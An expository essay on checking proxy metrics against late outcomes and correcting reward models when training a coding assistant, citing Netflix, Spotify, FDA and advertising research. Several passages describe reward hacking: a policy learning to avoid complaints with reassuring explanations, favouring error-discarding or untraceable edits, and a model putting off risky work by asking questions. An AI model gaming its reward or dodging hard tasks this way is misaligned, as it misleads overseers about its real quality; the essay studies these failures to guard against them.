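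In *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the work, the same algorithm did about as badly as waiting when it lacked the relationships learned from the old data. With them, it had less than half the regret of either alternative when new shows kept replacing old ones. After live tests, Spotify adopted the prediction method for its podcast recommendations, though the version it first tested did not deliberately explore.

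Podcasts suit this method unusually well, because the outcome is just a sum of daily signals and each day reveals another piece of it. A hidden defect reveals nothing until somebody finds it. But the absence of bad news is still informative. If a share *d* of edits will have a defect traced to them within 180 days, and engineers have found a share *F* of those defects by now, an edit with no defect so far has a remaining chance of

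*d*(1 − *F*) / (1 − *dF*)

With *d* = 10%, the chance falls to 5.3% when engineers have found half the defects and to 1.1% when they have found nine tenths. A company can use these figures instead of choosing a day after which it assumes an edit is clean. It has to estimate *F* separately for different kinds of edit, or it will still underestimate the chance of a defect in those whose defects take longest to find.

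When real outcomes do arrive, they can be too noisy to replace the prediction at once. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, works out how to weight the two when deciding whether to launch a change, using

*aP* + (1 − *a*)*Y*

where *P* is the measured effect on the proxy and *Y* the measured effect on the real goal. The best *a* is higher for a better proxy and falls towards zero as the experiment grows, so a very large experiment should rely on the real goal alone.

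### Using the prediction as a reward

So far, the index has only helped people choose between versions that already exist. If the company makes it the training reward instead, the policy will learn to produce whatever edits the index scores well. Applied to single edits, the invented rule gives four possible scores:

| Kept until evening | Complaint | Predicted chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 4% |
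| No | No | 19% |
| Yes | Yes | 34% |
| No | Yes | 49% |

The edit that discards errors is in the top row, and no edit can do better. Avoiding a complaint is worth twice as much as getting an edit kept, so training would strongly push the model to avoid complaints. The model could do that by writing better code or by giving a reassuring explanation.

Training also weakens comparability, because the old records describe edits by earlier models and each update moves the policy further from those models. The company may not notice, because "kept, no complaint" was already the most common pair of signals in the old records, so the signals still look familiar even if the edits are of a new kind.

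Searching through more versions also tends to select larger errors in the index. Suppose all the versions are equally good, and the index's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest-scoring of ten versions will look about 1.5 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 3.2 points. Training doesn't draw versions independently, but it does search through far more possibilities than people consider in a launch meeting.

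People at a launch meeting can also overrule the index. Sigerson and colleagues' participants thought it appropriate to adjust an estimate when decision-makers know how a new experiment differs from past ones. A training update doesn't include a step for such adjustments unless someone builds one in.

Some evidence suggests that predicted outcomes can work as an objective. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes an experiment in which Spotify ranked podcasts by their predicted long-term value to each listener. In the eighth week, those listeners spent 1.7% more time on podcasts across the app. Sigerson and colleagues also cite research by Yang and colleagues in which a policy trained on a surrogate index did about as well as one trained on the real long-term outcome. However, the test had little power to detect a difference.

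Spotify's experiment gave the ranking system few ways to exploit the prediction. A separate, unchanged model chose the candidate podcasts, so the new system could only reorder existing shows. A coding assistant has more ways to exploit a prediction because it writes its own candidates, including edits unlike any in the records used to build the index.

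## Checking a proxy against later outcomes

On the first day, the index predicted a defect rate of 9.1% for the new model and 10.0% for the old one. After 180 days, the coding company can count the actual defects from both models and see how accurate the prediction was.

### The procedure

1. Before the comparison starts, write down the late outcome and the date for measuring it. The company counts the defects that engineers trace to each edit by that edit's own 180th day, so an edit from June gets as much time as one from January.
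2. Record which checkpoint wrote each edit, and the proxy's value on that day. Composer's pace would mean 864 checkpoints in 180 days, and a defect is no use for comparing them if nobody knows which one caused it.
3. Keep some randomised comparisons running until the late outcome arrives. These are called *long-run experiments*. Without them, the company can't separate the effect of a new model from changes in the work people give it.
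4. Compare effects as well as individual cases. The early effect is the difference between the two models on the proxy, and the late effect is the difference between their real defect rates.
5. Check whether the early effect had the right sign, whether it had the right size, and whether it would have led to the right decision. Suppose the company will switch models only if defects fall by at least half a percentage point. If the index predicts a fall of 0.9 points and the real fall is 0.3, the sign was right but the decision was wrong.
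6. Repeat the check after training a model on the proxy, because training can break the link between the proxy and the outcome.

The date for checking a proxy against the real outcome should be set in advance, because a company that picks it after seeing the results can easily find one on which the proxy looks good. Ideally, the date should also come after the effect has settled. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) points out that if an effect is still growing or shrinking when an experiment ends, the daily results can't show its long-term size.

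Trends in the first few days of an experiment are mostly noise. Kohavi and colleagues describe a Microsoft experiment in which both groups received the same product. An apparent loss shrank for four days and seemed about to become a gain, but the difference then settled around zero. They recommend running such tests all the time, because if many more than 5% show a significant difference, something is wrong with the system.

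Microsoft also found that when it reused groups of users for new experiments, the effects of earlier experiments carried over. The effects of one 47-day experiment lasted until about the third week after it ended. A group that had a very bad experience because of a bug still hadn't fully recovered three months later. The coding company should therefore draw new random groups for each comparison.

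How long a checkpoint has to stay in use depends on the kind of work. An assistant writes each edit once, so the company can retire the checkpoint after a few weeks and wait for defects to appear. But if a chatbot's effect builds up through repeated use, some users have to stay on the same checkpoint for months. Sigerson and colleagues describe long experiments in which a team keeps updating the new version. Those experiments measure the combined effect of a series of versions, so the effect of any one version is hard to isolate.

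The company should also record requests that end without an edit. A model that puts off risky edits by asking questions, as Composer once did, will introduce few defects because it leaves the hard jobs undone.

### Good predictions for cases, wrong order for models

A proxy can predict very accurately which edits will cause defects and still misidentify which model causes more of them. In this invented example, the proxy gives each edit either a 2% or an 18% chance of causing a defect.

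| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of edits with a predicted chance of 2% | 50% | 52% |
| Share of edits with a predicted chance of 18% | 50% | 48% |
| Real defect rate among the 2% edits | 2% | 3% |
| Real defect rate among the 18% edits | 18% | 20% |
| Predicted defect rate overall | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Real defect rate overall | 10.0% | 11.2% |

The proxy predicts a small improvement from the new model, but the real defect rate rises by more than one percentage point. Checking the proxy edit by edit would not reveal this error, because with either model, the edits it rates as risky are at least six times as likely to cause a defect as the others.

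This happens because most of the variation between edits comes from the difficulty of the code, which the proxy measures well. Both models get the same mix of easy and difficult requests, so difficulty accounts for hardly any of the difference between them. That difference comes mainly from faults the proxy doesn't measure.

Hartog and colleagues found a related problem in DoorDash's experiments. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the early and late effects of a change are related in the same way as early and late behaviour (*p* = 0.000023). Predicting late effects directly from early effects was also more accurate than predicting each group's late behaviour and taking the difference between groups. They had only group averages, so this comparison doesn't include an index fitted to individual customers.

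Their test is a good model for other companies because it uses earlier experiments to predict later ones. They fitted each method to the oldest 50 to 140 experiments and used it to predict the next 50. A company that splits its experiments at random would use some later experiments to predict earlier ones, which it can't do in practice.

### How many edits and how many comparisons

The sample-size formula from the Penda trial also works for defects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10.0% to 9.1%, the company needs

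*n* = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.091 × 0.909) / 0.009² ≈ 16,700

independent edits from each model. If the assistant writes 400 edits a day, half with each model, collecting them takes 84 days. The last edits then need another 180 days, so the answer arrives almost nine months after the start.

Edits from the same repository tend to have similar defect rates, so they aren't fully independent. This matters most if the company assigns whole repositories to one model, which it might do to keep the two models from editing each other's code. The required number then grows by a factor of

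1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of edits per repository and *r* is the correlation between edits in the same repository. With 50 edits per repository and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.98, and the company needs about 33,000 edits per model.

A smaller experiment is likely to miss the effect and can also exaggerate it. With 2,000 edits per model, the standard error is 0.93 points, so a difference has to exceed 1.8 points to be statistically significant, but the real difference is 0.9 points. The experiment would have about a 16% chance of detecting it, and every significant result would be at least twice the real difference. A company that used only its significant results to measure effect sizes would badly misjudge the proxy's accuracy.

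Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in 2023 that rounding the corners of square buttons raised clicks by 55%. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) reported much larger tests that found little or no effect. Overestimates like the first result are known as the *winner's curse*.

Even very large experiments may be too small to measure the outcome that matters. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) reports eight large replications of popular web design changes. They lacked the statistical power to detect effects on revenue per user or purchases within a practical time, so the researchers measured clicks and additions to shopping carts instead. Only two of the eight showed a significant effect in the expected direction, and one showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. These results help evaluate the design changes, but they can't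 show whether clicks predict revenue.

Running an experiment for longer doesn't always make it more precise. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) treats the number of users and the number of days as separate choices. If users are independent, quadrupling their number halves the width of the confidence interval. But for sessions per user, Kohavi and colleagues found that a few extra weeks hardly narrowed the interval, because the differences between users grew as fast as the data. An experiment on a measure like this needs more users from the start.

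The number of comparisons matters too. Suppose the proxy led to the right decision in 19 of 20 comparisons. If *p* is the observed share and *n* the number of comparisons, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

If a proxy leads to the same decision as the later outcome in 19 of 20 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate runs from about 76% to 99%. With 190 of 200, which is also 95% agreement, the interval runs from about 91% to 97%. So 20 comparisons can't rule out a proxy that gives the wrong decision almost a quarter of the time.

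If the company sees no sign reversals in *n* comparisons, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, or about 15% after 20 comparisons and 1.5% after 200. At 400 edits a day, 20 comparisons of the size above would take about four and a half years, plus the wait for the last outcomes, so few companies will ever have a precise reversal rate for their own proxy.

Even a few comparisons between a proxy and later outcomes can be very informative, because it takes far less evidence to discover that a proxy is badly wrong than to establish that it is nearly always right. Sigerson and colleagues' participants agreed that it is often worth running at least some long-run experiments to validate an index.

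### How often early and late results agree online

Zhang and colleagues used 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, which together compared 1,098 new versions (*arms*) with control groups. The late outcome was a daily average over 63 days. The early signal was an autosurrogate, a prediction of that average from the first 14 daily values. Fitting the autosurrogate on the same members' behaviour before the test gave very similar results to fitting it on data from a similar test.

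If Netflix had launched every arm with a significant positive effect, its decisions using the two-week index would have agreed with its decisions at two months about 95% of the time. Of the arms Netflix would have launched using the index, 79% also passed at two months (the *precision*). Of the arms that passed at two months, Netflix would have launched 65% using the index (the *recall*).

These three figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 arms:

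| | Launch at two months | Don't launch at two months |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at two weeks | 62 | 17 |
| Don't launch at two weeks | 34 | 887 |

The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because most changes had no clear effect. A rule that never launched anything would have agreed with the two-month decision about 90% of the time. Precision and recall are more informative, and by those measures the early signal is useful but misses about a third of the good changes.

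The index would have launched about 87 of the 1,098 arms, and none of those had a significant negative effect at two months. This is good evidence that the index rarely led to harmful launches. But with so few arms, the true rate could be up to about 3% or 4%, and a little more if arms in the same test tend to be harmful together.

The index seems to have been worse at identifying harmful changes. About 79% of the two-month results and 86.5% of the index results were not significant. After subtracting the launches in the table, about 11% of arms were significantly negative at two months, but the index gave a significant negative result for fewer than 6%. It therefore missed around half of them. (These figures are approximate, because the published percentages are rounded.)

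Zhang and colleagues argue that two-week tests are still the better choice. With a recall of 65%, Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to get the same total benefit, and shorter tests would allow many more than that. This argument is convincing if Netflix has enough good ideas to test and extra tests cost little. A company with one new model every quarter can't make up for missed improvements by running more tests.

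The early signal is also part of the outcome, as with Spotify's podcasts. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the average is easier to predict than hidden defects.

Similarly, Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment at Microsoft in which a significant effect became a significant effect in the opposite direction because users got used to a change or tired of it. Significant effects more often grew in the same direction. But this result is about how a single measure changes during an experiment. A measure can move steadily in one direction and still be a bad proxy for something else, as queries and revenue were during the Bing bug.

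Microsoft's practice would also have hidden some reversals. Kohavi and colleagues saw little value in extending an experiment that was significantly negative after two weeks, so they would have missed any change that started badly but would have done well in its sixth month.

Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' 2026 workshop thought that sign reversals were rare, and that the published literature overstates their frequency because they make interesting stories. They also agreed that systematic public evidence is scarce. Long experiments are expensive, and companies mostly reserve them for their most important changes. The participants' judgement is valuable because they have seen many unpublished results, but nobody can reliably estimate how rare reversals are.

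All of this evidence comes from changes that people designed and then tested. Zhang and colleagues applied their index to old tests, so no algorithm had learned to raise it. Netflix could also choose not to launch a change when the result was unclear, and most of the agreement came from such cases. A training update, however, shifts the model towards whatever scored higher, even when the difference is tiny. The Netflix record is therefore good evidence for using an early signal to choose between finished models, but much weaker evidence for using one as a reward.

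### Cancer drugs approved on early measures

Medicine has a longer record of such checks, and the law requires them. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run an accelerated approval programme, which lets companies sell drugs for serious diseases based on an early measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. For cancer drugs, the measure is usually the response rate, the share of patients whose cancer shrinks or disappears. The company must then run a confirmatory trial.

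Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed all 166 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022, counting each use of a drug separately. By August 2024, 102 had become regular approvals, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still pending. The median time to regular approval was 3.1 years.

Confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer for 34 (33%) of the 102 drugs that gained regular approval. The rest passed the later check without a demonstrated effect on survival, though some may well extend lives, because a trial can be too small or too short to show it. Only 35 of the trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those (40%) showed an improvement.

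*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that in more than half of accelerated approvals, the confirmatory trials also used early, surrogate measures. The coding company would make the same mistake if it checked its same-day index against complaints in the first month and called the index validated.

Naci and colleagues estimated how much early access to drugs benefited patients in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. About 179,000 patients received drugs under 90 accelerated approvals between 2012 and 2020. Only 45% of these patients received a drug that extended survival. That estimate is generous, because they assigned any prescription with several possible uses to the one with a survival benefit.

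The benefits were also very uneven. Early access added an estimated 76,000 years of life, and 68% of those years came from three of the 90 approvals. All 90 approvals rested on promising early measures, so those measures were a poor guide to the size of the benefit. The programme may still have been worthwhile for patients overall, since those three approvals helped many people.

Timing can bias a record like this. Drugs that extended survival took a median of 2.2 years to gain regular approval, while the others took 3.7 years, so judging the programme by its first completed trials would have been too optimistic. Early labels for code are too pessimistic, because defects show up first.

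Starting the later check early greatly shortens the wait for an answer. Drugs with accelerated approval took a median of 2.8 years to reach regular approval when the confirmatory trial was already under way at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it wasn't. Better-organised companies or more promising drugs may explain some of this gap, but part of it is the head start. The coding company should start its long-run experiment when it starts using the proxy, while it still has the old model to compare with.

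Naci and colleagues also note that regulators have been slow to act even after confirmatory trials failed. A company can avoid some of this delay by deciding in advance what result would make it stop using a proxy.

The medical record is closer to training than Netflix's in one way, because companies develop and regulators approve drugs that do well on the early measure, which favors drugs whose early results exaggerate their value. Unlike a model in training, though, a drug doesn't change in response to its score. The record also leaves out drugs that failed on the early measure, so we can't tell from it how many of those would have helped.

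### Noise that early and late measures share

Chance can make a useless proxy look good. If the new model happens to get more of the difficult requests, it will have more complaints on the first day and more defects by day 180, even when the two models are equally good. Over many experiments, accidents like this create a correlation between the measured early and late effects.

Sigerson and colleagues describe a *placebo experiment* for detecting the problem. The company takes an old experiment, shuffles the labels that show which model wrote each edit, and recalculates the early and late effects. The shuffled groups differ only by chance, so the true effects are zero. If early and late effects are still correlated over many shuffles, the correlation comes from shared noise.

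The size of the error depends on four quantities. Let *V* be the variance of the true early effects across experiments, and *C* their covariance with the true late effects. Let *v* be the variance of the noise in the early effects, and *c* its covariance with the noise in the late effects. The true slope, which is the late effect to expect for each unit of early effect, is *C*/*V*. But a line through the measured effects has a slope of about

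(*C* + *c*) / (*V* + *v*)

Suppose *V* = 1, *v* = 4 and *c* = 3. A useful proxy with *C* = 0.8 has a true slope of 0.8 and a measured slope of 0.76. A worthless proxy with *C* = 0 has a true slope of 0 but a measured slope of 0.60, so the company could hardly tell the two apart. Running more experiments of the same size wouldn't help, because each one adds the same kind of noise. But if each experiment had 16 times as many edits, the worthless proxy's measured slope would fall to 0.15.

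The company can also remove the shared noise by splitting each experiment at random into halves, A and B. It measures the early effect in A and the late effect in B. If A happened to get difficult requests, that doesn't affect the late result in B, so only the true effects still make the two move together. The estimate is

Cov(early effect in A, late effect in B) / Cov(early effect in A, early effect in B)

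On average, the numerator equals *C* and the denominator equals *V*, so with many experiments the ratio gives the true slope: 0.8 for the useful proxy and 0 for the worthless one. With few experiments, or very small true effects, the denominator can be close to zero and the estimate can be far from the true slope. The halves also have to be independent, so edits from the same repository should usually go into the same half.

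Chou ran this kind of check on 15 Netflix tests with 50 arms to see whether effects on clicks predict effects on plays. Splitting hardly changed the slope, so shared noise was not a serious problem there. But a typical arm had about 5 million people, and a company with a few thousand edits per model should expect much more noise.

### Which experiments run long, and what they apply to

Companies don't choose at random which experiments to continue. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams usually end ordinary experiments early if the effect is very large in either direction, and they are especially quick to end those that look bad. They reserve the longest experiments for the most important changes. Experts may also continue an experiment because they noticed something the proxy doesn't measure.

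As a result, a company may have plenty of evidence about what happens after a good early result and very little about a bad one. It then has to assume that the proxy is equally reliable for both. The two-week results at Netflix suggest that this assumption can be wrong.

Choosing experiments by their early results also makes effects seem to fade. The experiments with the best first two weeks were partly lucky, so their later results will be lower on average even if the true effect never changes. To avoid both problems, the company could pick a few experiments at random at the start and run each to the end unless it causes serious harm.

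A check on one kind of change may also not apply to another, as Sigerson and colleagues' participants warned about notification and ranking tests, and it can go out of date even for the same kind. Hartog and colleagues' data support this. They compared each of about 1,000 results with the 50 experiments whose early effects were most similar. In about 77% of cases, that group followed a significantly different line from the remaining experiments.

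At least one participant disagreed, thinking a broad enough measure could work for several classes of change. Both views could be right if what matters is how a change produces its effect. New instructions and a new model might both reduce defects by making the assistant read more of the code before editing, and a proxy that measures this could work for both. But a company that has only tested the proxy on new instructions would be guessing if it relied on the proxy for a new model.

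Short experiments also include too many heavy users, because people who rarely open the product may not appear in the first two weeks. If the programmers who use the assistant every day are also the ones who catch its faults, the early comparison will make both models look safer than they are.

People can also make a proxy unreliable by deliberately raising it, as a team would by scheduling notifications to increase day-7 activity. Old experiments can't show this effect because nobody was gaming the measure at the time. Training a model on the proxy with reinforcement learning has the same effect, even if nobody intends it, so checking the proxy on models that were never trained on it is only a starting point.

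### Checking again after training on the proxy

Simulations by Chou show why a proxy can look good in past experiments and still cause trouble when a company relies on it heavily. If a company launches every change that significantly improves the proxy, it will launch some changes that have no effect on the real goal. With larger experiments, it launches a larger share of the changes that don't affect the goal, unless effects on the proxy and the goal are perfectly correlated.

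With the variances in Chou's simulation and a correlation of 0.8, the company would launch about 28% of the useless changes with 1,000 people per group and about 42% with 10,000. The share approaches 50% as the groups grow. Almost every change moves the proxy a little for reasons unrelated to the goal, and a large enough experiment detects those movements. Training resembles a very large experiment that measures only the proxy, so it can reinforce many such movements.

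The coding company should therefore save several checkpoints from a training run and compare each with the original model in a randomised experiment. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented, and the original defect rate is 10%):

| Updates on the proxy | Predicted change in defect rate (points) | Real change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 200 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| 800 | −2.0 | +0.4 |

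After 50 updates, the prediction is nearly right. After 200, the model is still improving, but only slightly more than half as much as predicted. After 800, the model has its best index score but is worse than the original. A company that checked only the first checkpoint would have approved the proxy and kept training.

The company would need about 90,000 edits from each model to show that the last model is worse than the original, because their real defect rates differ by only 0.4 points. But the index predicted a defect rate of 8.0% and the real rate is 10.4%, a gap of 2.4 points that the company could detect with about 2,500 edits from each model. It could therefore learn that the proxy had stopped working long before it could prove that the model had got worse.

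## Using late outcomes to correct training

The coding company now knows that its index stopped working somewhere between 200 and 800 updates. It could just go back to an earlier model, but it can also use its 180 days of defect records to improve the reward for the next round of training.

### The slow outer loop

The fast loop continues as before, with same-day rewards and frequent updates. The company also runs a second loop around it, which goes only as fast as the real outcomes arrive.

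1. Store the request, the surrounding code, the edit, the checkpoint, the same-day signals and the reward. Version control keeps the edit, but not the request or the reward.
2. Join the outcome to this record when it arrives. An edit that reaches its 180th day without a traced defect counts as clean.
3. Re-estimate the proxy by refitting the index on the newly completed records, which include edits from more recent checkpoints.
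4. Retrain the *reward model*, a model that reads an edit and predicts how good it is.
5. Decide whether to keep the current policy, continue training it with the new reward, or roll back to an earlier checkpoint.

In the example, restoring the checkpoint saved after 200 updates would immediately lower the defect rate by 1.1 points. To keep that improvement, the company would also have to change the reward, because further training on the old index would probably cause the same problem again.

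Some late findings can also become early tests. Now that the company knows about the unrecorded payments, it can run the failed-payment check on every checkpoint before release.

### Why the reward model gets more from an old outcome

A policy update needs actions from the current policy, and a 180-day-old edit came from a very different one. The reward model can still use old edits to learn what leads to defects, because an edit is just as faulty whichever checkpoint wrote it. The reward model can then score fresh rollouts, so the policy trains on its own current behaviour.

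Training a reward model on late outcomes also gets more use out of each label. At 400 edits a day, 180 days produce 72,000 labelled edits. Each label could be used directly for one or two weak updates to a policy that has since changed, but a reward model trained on the labelled edits can score every rollout in the next run.

Late outcomes can correct training only while the assistant's new edits resemble the old ones. Suppose a third of its fixes now retry failed payments, but only 0.5% of the old edits did. The company then has 360 examples of retries to learn from, and if a tenth of those caused defects, it has only 36 examples of defects. The reward model will still score every retry, and training will favor the kinds of retry that the model scores too highly.

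### Training while the labels are still arriving

Advertising systems have dealt with this problem for years, though their outcomes arrive sooner. They predict whether someone will click on an advertisement or buy the product, and they need recent data because campaigns and users keep changing. But a recent click that hasn't led to a purchase may still lead to one later.

One solution is to treat a missing response as a "no" and correct the label if a response arrives later. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) describes doing this for clicks on video advertisements at Twitter, where even a five-minute delay in updating the model could badly hurt its performance. When a user sees an advertisement, it immediately enters the training data marked as unclicked. If the user later clicks, a second copy enters,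 marked as clicked.

The duplicates bias the data in a predictable way. If users click on 20 of 100 advertisements, the model sees 120 examples, of which 20 are clicks, or 16.7%. In general, if *p* is the true click rate and *b* the rate in the training data, then

*b* = *p* / (1 + *p*), so *p* = *b* / (1 − *b*)

The system can therefore train on the biased data and convert its predictions afterwards, or it can weight clicked examples by 1 + *p* and unclicked ones by (1 − *p*)(1 + *p*), using the model's estimate of *p*. In a week-long live test, these corrections raised revenue per thousand requests by 54% and 55% compared with uncorrected training. The test ignored advertisers' budgets, so the gain in normal use could differ. A third correction did as well as these two on stored data but became unstable after two days of live training.

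Another solution is to wait for a fixed time before assigning a label. *Real Negatives Matter* (Gu, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) compared several versions of this at Alibaba, using purchase records from its shopping site, Taobao, and from the advertising company Criteo. The ranking score is the chance that the model rates a random buyer above a random non-buyer. Log loss measures the error in the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

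| Training on new data | Criteo: ranking | Criteo: log loss | Taobao: ranking | Taobao: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (older model) | 0.8075 | 0.5425 | 0.6087 | 0.7693 |
| Wait 15 minutes, never correct | 0.7989 | 0.6149 | 0.6395 | 0.7754 |
| Label "no" at once, correct later | 0.8347 | 0.4302 | 0.6368 | 0.7444 |
| Wait 15 minutes, correct later | 0.8348 | 0.4079 | 0.6427 | 0.6756 |
| Gu and colleagues' method | 0.8394 | 0.3943 | 0.6483 | 0.6550 |
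| True labels at once (impossible in practice) | 0.8429 | 0.3891 | 0.6537 | 0.6436 |

On the Criteo data, training on fresh examples with uncorrected labels worked worse than no new training. Only 35% of purchases came within 15 minutes, so most buyers were labeled as non-buyers in training. On Taobao, where 55% came within 15 minutes, the same approach improved the ranking but made the predicted probabilities slightly worse.

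Gu and colleagues' method trains the model on every example a second time, once the example's label has settled, including examples of people who never bought anything. It also reweights the data to remove the bias. On the Criteo dataset, waiting longer than about three days before the second pass made little difference. They conclude that the model already learns what is new in the data on the first pass, and that the second mainly corrects the labels.

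The best waiting time depends on how quickly conditions change and how many labels are wrong. Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, proves that a moderate wait can beat immediate labels when the total time for collecting data is fixed. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) points out that one common reweighting method has the same trade-off, since a longer deadline gives more accurate labels but discards recent data. The method helps only when a meaningful share of the labels is wrong.

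### Modelling the delay

A system can also predict how long purchases take. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe a method from the video company Kuaishou based on the identity

P(purchase within an hour) = P(purchase within 30 days) × *F*

where *F* is the share of those purchases that arrive in the first hour. If 6% of clicks lead to a purchase within an hour and *F* is 30%, then 20% will lead to one within 30 days. One-hour labels can't distinguish a product that few people buy from one that people buy slowly, so the system has to learn *F* from late purchases.

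Recent arrivals distort the estimate of the delay, and the same would happen with defects. Suppose half of an assistant's defects surface after one month and half after six, and the company's output has grown from 1,000 edits a month to 4,000. Four fifths of the defects that surface today will then come from month-old edits, because there are more of those edits. The company would wrongly conclude that most defects surface after one month. TWICE corrects for this by accounting for the number of purchases expected from the clicks of each earlier period.

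In TWICE, late purchases update only the model of the delay, while the main model learns only from recent clicks. When Li and colleagues let late purchases update the main model too, its ranking score fell from 0.8413 to 0.8395 on the Criteo data and from 0.9185 to 0.9153 on their own. The drops are small, but the one on Criteo is about a quarter of the 0.0073 gap between uncorrected one-hour labels and perfect labels. This is some evidence for using old outcomes to correct an auxiliary model instead of the one that acts, though TWICE's main model makes predictions rather than generating text.

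In an eight-day live test on 10% of traffic, TWICE raised revenue by 1.9% and purchases by 2.1% over a system that already corrected for delay. These gains are far smaller than Twitter's, as one would expect against a stronger baseline.

The coding company can use all these methods to keep its index and reward model up to date. They are less suitable for the policy itself, because relabelling an old edit doesn't undo the updates that followed from rewarding it. Nearly all of the advertising methods also predict only whether a purchase will happen, while the company would need to account for some defects costing more than others. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) comes closer to this by extending the methods to predict how much people spend.

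### Alternating between a proxy and an expert

Correcting the reward model once isn't enough, because the policy keeps changing. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested how much expert feedback it takes to keep correcting the reward model.

They trained the open model Qwen3-8B to write short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model played the expert, writing detailed feedback and giving each piece a score. The proxy was a grader built from the same model as the policy. Their procedure had four steps:

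1. Train the policy against the proxy.
2. Stop after a fixed number of updates, or when the expert's scores start to fall.
3. Collect the expert's feedback on fresh outputs.
4. Update the proxy and resume training.

For comparison, training directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 samples, raised the expert's score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of that gain each method recovered and how many fewer expert samples it used.

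| Treatment of the proxy | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it unchanged | 8% | 39% |
| Rewrite its grading instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retrain it on the expert's feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Retraining clearly worked better than new instructions. For research plans, new instructions did no better than the unchanged proxy. For stories, the lightest retraining schedule used 3,000 expert samples at the start and another 1,500 every 500 updates.

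Agreement between the proxy and the expert fell as training changed the model's behaviour, and the same change limits the use of old labels. In some later rounds, the expert's scores fell even though they were still positively correlated with the proxy's. So a company that refits its index and finds a positive correlation can't assume it is safe to resume training.

Written feedback also mattered a great deal, since a proxy trained only on the expert's numerical scores went wrong within 200 updates in every round. The coding company's defect labels are even cruder than these scores, so the company should keep the engineers' explanations of what caused each defect and train the reward model on those too.

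Ye and Benton tried only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and their expert was a language model that could answer immediately. Their sample counts are encouraging for the coding company, which collects 1,500 labels in under four days. But one of their runs updated the proxy's instructions four times, which would take the company about two years if it had to wait 180 days before each update. During those waits, engineers could review fresh edits, as the expert did, and the company could use the late outcomes to check the engineers' judgement.

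Cursor expects users to give fewer but clearer judgements as Composer takes on longer jobs, and Jackson and colleagues are adapting Composer's training to this change. The training needs large batches, so if each user gave a tenth as many judgements, a batch would take ten times as long to fill unless more people used Composer. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would split the feedback among them.

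### Whether late outcomes should shape the reward

The outer loop described so far rests on the assumption that a reward should follow real outcomes as closely as possible. Advocates of learning from experience, including the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), want rewards based on long-run consequences so that a model can learn things no human judge would have predicted and isn't limited by the judge's mistakes.

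Forecasting provides some evidence that this can work. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions about news events whose outcomes were already known, showing it only articles that predated each outcome. If the model gave an event a probability *p*, its reward was log *p* if the event happened and log(1 − *p*) if it didn't. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training reduced the model's average squared error from 0.247 to 0.179, compared with 0.211 for a model seven times its size.

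Forecasting avoids the two main difficulties with late rewards. The outcome doesn't depend on the forecast, so a developer can score any number of new forecasts against the same past event, and the data never become stale. The model also can't improve its score by interfering with the event. But a coding assistant's edits cause the outcomes that the company measures, so the forecasting results provide little evidence about whether it would be safe to reward the assistant for those outcomes.

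Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, want to keep outcomes out of the reward. They also rule out including scores "reverse-engineered from outcomes" in the overseer's approval, because those would bring back the incentive to game the outcome measure.

This could happen with the company's defect count, which includes only defects that engineers trace to an edit. Later faults may be harder to trace to an edit that spreads a change across many files, so edits like this will have good records. A reward model trained on those records will score them highly, and the assistant will learn to write more of them. An engineer judging the edits beforehand would have no reason to prefer them.

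It's harder to say what an overseer should be allowed to learn from the past. An engineer who distrusts edits that discard errors has probably seen the damage they cause, and barring her from using all such knowledge would make her judgement worse. The important difference seems to be whether the overseer can explain the reason for a preference. The engineer can explain why discarding an error is dangerous, but a reward model fitted to defect counts may favor untraceable edits without anyone noticing.

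In the discussion under the post by Farquhar and colleagues, one participant suggested a compromise in which the evaluator learns, to a limited extent, from how well its decisions turn out. Another replied that this evaluator would be motivated partly by long-term reward and partly by its original values, with no guarantee about the mixture. This worry is also reasonable for the outer loop, since each retraining moves the reward model closer to whatever scores well on the outcome measure.

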